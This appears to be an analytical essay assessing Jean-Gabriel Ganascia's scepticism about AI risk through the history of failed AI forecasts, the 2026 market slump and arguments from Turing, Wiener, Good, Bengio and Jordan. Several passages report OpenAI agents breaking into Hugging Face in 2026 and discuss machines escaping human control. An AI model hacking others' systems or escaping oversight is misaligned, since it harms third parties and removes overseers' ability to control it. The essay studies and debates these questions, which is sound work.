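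Turing's forecast for the imitation game also came true late. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had each judge exchange text with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then say which was the person. When the language model GPT-4.5 had been told to adopt a humanlike persona, judges chose it as the person 73% of the time. Turing's forecast required only 30%. Judges chose ELIZA, Weizenbaum's 1960s chatbot, 23% of the time.

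| Forecast | Due | Outcome | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computer is world chess champion | 1967–68 | A program beat the reigning champion in 1997 | About 30 years |
| A computer discovers and proves an important new theorem | 1967–68 | AI proofs of famous conjectures in 2026; EQP's result in 1996 on a lower standard | About 30 to 60 years |
| Judges identify the machine at most 70% of the time after five minutes | About 2000 | Judges identified GPT-4.5 27% of the time in 2025 | About 25 years |

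The other two forecasts are harder to judge. Computers were already composing music in 1957, but critics have no agreed test of "considerable aesthetic value". The forecast about psychology failed as Simon worded it, since most psychological theories are still not programs or descriptions of programs.

So the forecasters were right that machines would manage three difficult tasks, but they were badly wrong about the dates and also wrong about the method. Dreyfus records that in 1958 Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote that machines could gain the problem-solving power they needed with only "moderate extrapolation" from existing programs. The language models that now pass Turing's test learn from enormous amounts of text, and nobody could have built them by adding rules of thumb to the Logic Theorist.

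The sceptics' record is no better. Dreyfus accurately described the field's pattern of early, dramatic success followed by sudden, unexpected difficulty. But he concluded that progress on the harder kinds of intelligent activity would require an entirely different sort of computer, with the human brain as the only prototype. Today's neural networks borrow an idea from the brain, but they run on digital computers.

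### Is a third winter coming?

In 2026 people began asking whether the cycle was about to repeat. In September IMN, a neuroscience institute in Bordeaux, announced an article by one of its researchers with the question "Vers un troisième hiver de l'intelligence artificielle ?" (towards a third AI winter?). *Nicolas Rougier dans The Conversation* (IMN, 2026) says that colossal investments are slow to produce returns, that many experts fear a financial bubble, and that tension between excessive expectations and real progress has existed throughout the field's history.

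Two months later, a fall in technology stocks made the question more urgent. On 5 November, Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) reported that the Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies, many in technology, was on course to lose more than $2 trillion in value. The chipmaker Nvidia lost 9% and its rival AMD 15%. Investors worried about financing, delays in building data centres and the returns on AI spending, and feared that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow construction. Oreskovic (2026), in *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*, linked the fall to voters' rejection of data centres two days earlier.

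These were fears about paying for AI and getting permission to build it. In 1966 and 1973, critics complained that the programs didn't work. This time capability was still rising while share prices fell, and the proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis appeared within weeks of the sell-off. A winter also requires a lasting fall in funding and interest, which is more than a single bad day on the market.

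Working technology would not rule out another AI winter. XCON worked, but it was very expensive to maintain. If investors decide that data centres cost more than they earn, laboratories will have less computing power for new models, and progress could slow for financial rather than technical reasons.

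## How does he get from this history to today's fears, and does the step hold?

In his shorter texts, Ganascia doesn't spell out an argument from AI's failed forecasts to the fear of superintelligence. But his article in The UNESCO Courier goes from reckless pronouncements through the dark years to the conclusion that machines pose no existential threat, and a reader can easily take the history as the reason for the conclusion. Written out, the argument would be:

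1. Early AI researchers made extravagant predictions. Ganascia says this outright and gives Simon's chess forecast as his example.
2. The predictions failed and AI got a bad press. He says that progress was slow and that people heavily criticised the researchers later.
3. People who predict the Singularity are making claims of the same kind. He comes closest to saying this in 2024, when he remarked that Vinge's date had passed and nothing had happened.
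4. Their warnings therefore deserve the same doubt as Simon's forecast. The reader has to supply this step.

The reason he actually gives in 2018 is different. He lists three fears about AI: that it will make work scarce, erode people's freedom, and replace humanity. He answers the first two by describing what is happening. Work is changing but not disappearing, he says, and freedom can survive if people stay vigilant about their private lives. He answers the fear of replacement by arguing that machines have only technological autonomy, meaning a chain of physical causes from taking in information to making a decision. They have no moral autonomy, because they have no will and pursue the objectives people assign to them.

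That is a claim about what machines are, and it would be just as strong if a computer had become chess champion in 1967 rather than decades later. So there are two arguments to assess, and the historical one depends on how well he describes the people he is criticising.

### Vinge, Kurzweil and the pause letter

Ganascia's clearest example of a failed prediction of the Singularity is Vinge's, but Vinge's range runs to 2030, so the prediction hasn't failed yet. Leroux and Larivée also misdate it in *Les promesses de la singularité technologique* (2025), a critique that builds on Ganascia's 2017 book. They write that Vinge predicted 2023 and later corrected himself to 2030, but both dates come from the same 1993 essay.

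Ganascia is more convincing about Kurzweil's use of a remark by von Neumann. The remark is known from a tribute that the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam published in 1958, after von Neumann's death. Ulam recalled a conversation about accelerating technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue. Ulam doesn't mention machines more intelligent than people, so Kurzweil can't claim von Neumann's authority for that idea, though the remark does describe a radical change in human affairs.

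Ganascia is also right that exponential growth in technology doesn't show that technology will overtake people. Believers in the Singularity often cite Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, but that number doesn't show what anyone will manage to compute. Le blog de Benari's *The pseudo-scientific vision of the evolution reviewed by the preachers*, a favourable review of the 2017 book, adds that Kurzweil puts everything from the first cells to the personal computer on one exponential curve, and that the mass extinctions don't fit it. These are good reasons to reject Kurzweil's law, but not to dismiss worries about AI that don't rely on it.

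His account of the pause letter is less careful. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Ganascia told Visionary Marketing that the signatories wanted to stop generative AI, and he included Geoffrey Hinton among them, though Hinton didn't sign. The letter asked whether people should develop "nonhuman minds" that might replace us. Ganascia replied that in all his years in the field he had never seen one, which doesn't answer whether people should build one.

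Ganascia also distrusts the warnings because of who gives them. When Altman says machines will take over, Ganascia hears an expert telling the public that it knows nothing and should leave everything to him. Musk offers to protect people from AI by putting chips in their heads, and Ganascia says Musk would then decide what was in them. According to Leroux and Larivée, the 2017 book describes such people as pyromaniac firefighters, who raise the alarm about a fire they are helping to start.

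Many academics share his suspicion. Barfield (2025) reported in *Startups and academics clash over whether superhuman AI is really coming into* that Altman saw AGI "coming into view" while many researchers dismissed such claims as marketing spin. In HEC Paris' *Are We All Wrong About AI?*, researchers with more than 25 years in the field say that AGI is still far off and generative models won't lead to it.

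It makes sense to discount what people say about their own products. Leroux and Larivée give an example from 2022, when the head of Nvidia declared Moore's law dead while launching new graphics chips, and the head of Intel declared it alive a few days later. Each statement suited the speaker's company, but one of them may still have been true, and only evidence about the chips themselves could show which.

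### Late forecasts, and more recent ones

Three of the early forecasts came true, but decades late. The record therefore shows that AI researchers were bad at predicting when advances would come. It is much weaker evidence that they were wrong about what machines could eventually do, which is what the fear of superintelligence is about.

Ganascia's best reply is that a prediction without a deadline is worthless, because nobody can refute it and a government can't tell whether to prepare for 2030 or 2300. This is a fair complaint about anyone who picks a new date whenever the old one passes. It may soon apply to Laurent Alexandre, a French doctor and essayist. In the interview *Les politiques sont perdus face à l'IA*, he says that AI should surpass the intelligence of almost all humans in 2027, and that superintelligence will arrive during the next French president's term. He adds that researchers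 who thought AI would never solve high-level mathematical problems now find it outperforming them. If his 2027 prediction fails, people should remember that when he offers another date.

But some of the most careful recent forecasters have made the opposite mistake, underestimating how quickly AI would progress. In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate prediction) when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. The superforecasters gave it a 2.3% chance by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached that standard in July 2025.

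This is only one question, and winning a mathematics medal falls far short of the Singularity. Still, lowering those odds further because of the 1957 forecasts would have made them less accurate.

Sceptics can be overconfident in their forecasts too. In November 2025 Laurence Devillers, a French specialist in human-machine interaction, told DirectIndustry (2025) that language models were reaching saturation and that superintelligence was a kind of illusion. She said that tools which process little besides text could not produce a plan of action and would "remain reactive". Less than a year later, agents built by OpenAI hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, which would have been hard to do without a plan. Her mistake should count against today's sceptics if the overconfidence of the 1950s counts against today's believers.

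### Warnings from people with nothing to sell

Simon promised machines that he wanted, while some of his contemporaries warned about the same machines. The failure of his promise doesn't show that their warnings were wrong.

In a 1951 lecture, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing said that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip our feeble powers, and that at some stage we should "have to expect the machines to take control". Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, worried that a machine might act too fast for people to interfere in time, so they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it was "the purpose which we really desire". I. J. Good (1965), a mathematician who had worked with Turing during the war, argued in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* that a machine that surpassed people at every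 intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could build a better one, which could do the same. The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, "provided that the machine is docile enough" to tell them how to control it.

Ganascia could answer that warnings are often also promises, since saying that a product might destroy the world implies that it is extraordinarily powerful. Good's paper fits this reply rather well. He began it by saying that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and he thought it more likely than not that somebody would build one in the twentieth century, though nobody did. Altman also fits, since he signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI in May 2023 while running the company that made ChatGPT.

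But Wiener had no such machine to sell, and his argument contains no date. The reply doesn't work well against Yoshua Bengio either. Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, is now one of the most prominent people warning about catastrophe. According to a summary in Stellar Moments' *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), he told a French interviewer in January that people can't rely on unplugging a dangerous system, and that time for effective governance is running out.

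Ganascia's most outspoken ally is Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning who now works at Inria in Paris. In a long interview with Libération in October (Cerf 2026, *Michael I. Jordan on AI*), he calls superintelligence a science-fiction term and the companies' calls for a slowdown "theater". He suspects that once the companies are listed on the stock exchange, they will tell shareholders that they missed a target because they were busy saving humanity. He is just as scathing about Jacob Coxon, a young researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September over the threat to humanity. But even Jordan says that Bengio is "a little different", because his work bears directly on safety.

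Wrongly dismissing a warning can also do more harm than wrongly dismissing a promise. Sponsors who refused to believe Simon would have saved some money. A government that ignores a correct warning about a catastrophe loses far more, so it may reasonably act on weaker evidence. Ganascia could reply that people can imagine any number of catastrophes and that no government can prepare for all of them. That is true, so a warning needs an argument behind it. Wiener and Good supplied arguments, and answering them requires showing where they go wrong, which the outcome of Simon's chess forecast doesn't do.

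### Old failures and new methods

The Logic Theorist, with its handwritten rules, has very little in common with ChatGPT. If programs like it stopped improving in the 1960s, it isn't obvious why we should infer much from that about programs like ChatGPT.

Ganascia could say that the overpromising comes from people, whatever methods they use. Admirers of the Perceptron promised too much in 1958, and the sellers of expert systems did so again in the 1980s. Leroux and Larivée give a more recent example, drawn partly from his 2017 book. The European Union put about a billion dollars into the Human Brain Project, which aimed to simulate the brain on a supercomputer. More than a hundred researchers protested about its aims, cost and management.

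This reply gives us a good reason to distrust confident people in AI, whichever technique they favour. But it is only about the speakers, and to answer the question of what the systems will do, somebody has to look at how they work.

Jordan does try to do this when he discusses Hinton. By his account, Hinton believes that researchers have worked out how the brain operates and can reproduce it in silicon. They could then make as many copies as they liked and combine what the copies learned, producing exponential growth and superintelligence. Jordan says none of these steps is credible. His case about the brain is strong, because neuroscientists are far from understanding it. He goes too far in dismissing the copies, because engineers routinely train many copies of a network at once and merge what they have learned. Whether this leads to superintelligence is a separate question, but it is at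 least a question about machines.

### Does a machine need a will to be dangerous?

Ganascia's argument from moral autonomy has an unstated premise. He says that machines have no will of their own and concludes that they can't threaten humanity's existence. This follows only if such a threat requires a will. He defends the claim that machines have no will at length, drawing on Pascal, but he assumes the other premise without defending it.

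Arthur Samuel, whose checkers program had by then learned to beat him, made nearly the same argument in 1960. Wiener had discussed the program as evidence that machines can go beyond their designers. Samuel replied in the same journal that a machine "does not possess a will", and that any intentions it seems to have are its programmer's or derive from them. Wiener could have agreed, because he feared that people would give a fast machine the wrong purpose and notice too late, not that the machine would rebel. The machine he had in mind is the one Ganascia describes, which stays bound to the objectives we have assigned to it. The golem, which Ganascia treats as the ancestor of these fears, also sometimes does harm by obeying. In one story it floods the house because someone told it to fetch water and nobody told it to stop.

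The hacking of Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 looks more like this than like a rebellion. Jordan told Cerf that it was above all bad engineering. He said OpenAI was running "rather stupid experiments" in which it let its agents do whatever they wanted and encouraged them. He mocked the people who decided that the agents were self-aware and looking for a way to destroy humans.

This account doesn't require the agents to have a will. If Jordan is right, they were doing what people had encouraged them to do, so Ganascia's claim is true of them if it means only that their aims came from people. But he needs the claim to mean that such machines are no danger to the rest of us, and the fact that the agents' aims came from people did not protect Hugging Face.

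Jordan adds that chemical engineers would never have allowed explosions just to see how badly things could go wrong. This is a good criticism of the laboratories, but the comparison is awkward for Ganascia because chemicals have no will either, and engineers still take elaborate precautions against the harm chemicals can do.

Ganascia's best reply is that a break-in is nowhere near the end of humanity. He is right, and one hacked platform doesn't prove that AI threatens our existence. But the break-in does show that a machine can get into other people's computers without a will of its own. So to conclude that AI poses no existential threat because it has no will, he also needs an argument about how much damage such a machine could do.

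He seems to half accept this himself. He told Visionary Marketing that it is "absolutely essential" that machines don't make decisions on their own, and that they must always remain under our will and control. He would not need to insist on this if machines could not escape our control. His own team works on what he calls computational ethics, in which a machine examines the consequences of its possible actions and chooses those that best fit the rules people have given it. People who worry about superintelligence want much the same thing, but they fear that nobody knows how to write the rules well enough.

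Ganascia tends to move the dispute to consciousness, which he calls the crux of the problem. In the same interview he says that Bengio co-authored an 88-page article explaining that today's machines show signs of it. He appears to mean *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues. That paper concluded that no current system was conscious, though it reported no obvious technical barrier to building systems with the relevant features. In any case, whether people can unplug a system in time doesn't depend on whether it is conscious.

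Andler and Khamassi offer a more useful definition of autonomy: the capacity to set one's own goals and actions, and to order the actions so as to reach the goals. They think there can be no AGI without some degree of it. Like Ganascia, they doubt that AGI is inevitable, and they say it may never come. But they expect AI more powerful than today's, and they think that joining AI to robotics reopens the question of autonomy, which the field has long neglected. Autonomy in this sense comes in degrees. A machine might choose many of its own intermediate goals while pursuing a goal that a person gave it, and Ganascia's categories of technical and moral autonomy have no obvious place for it.

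His latest published statement on the subject appears to be the Visionary Marketing interview of October 2024, though he has spoken in public since and may have more to say. FMSH's *A.I. explained to humans*, the abstract for his March 2025 talk in Paris, warns that generated images pass for photographs of things that never happened, with "potentially disastrous political consequences". In March 2026, a few months before OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, he took part in a debate at the city's Catholic university. ICP's *Rencontrez Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, ancien Président du Comité d’éthique du CNRS* announced that the debate would cover whether a tipping point was near and whether machines would soon become conscious.
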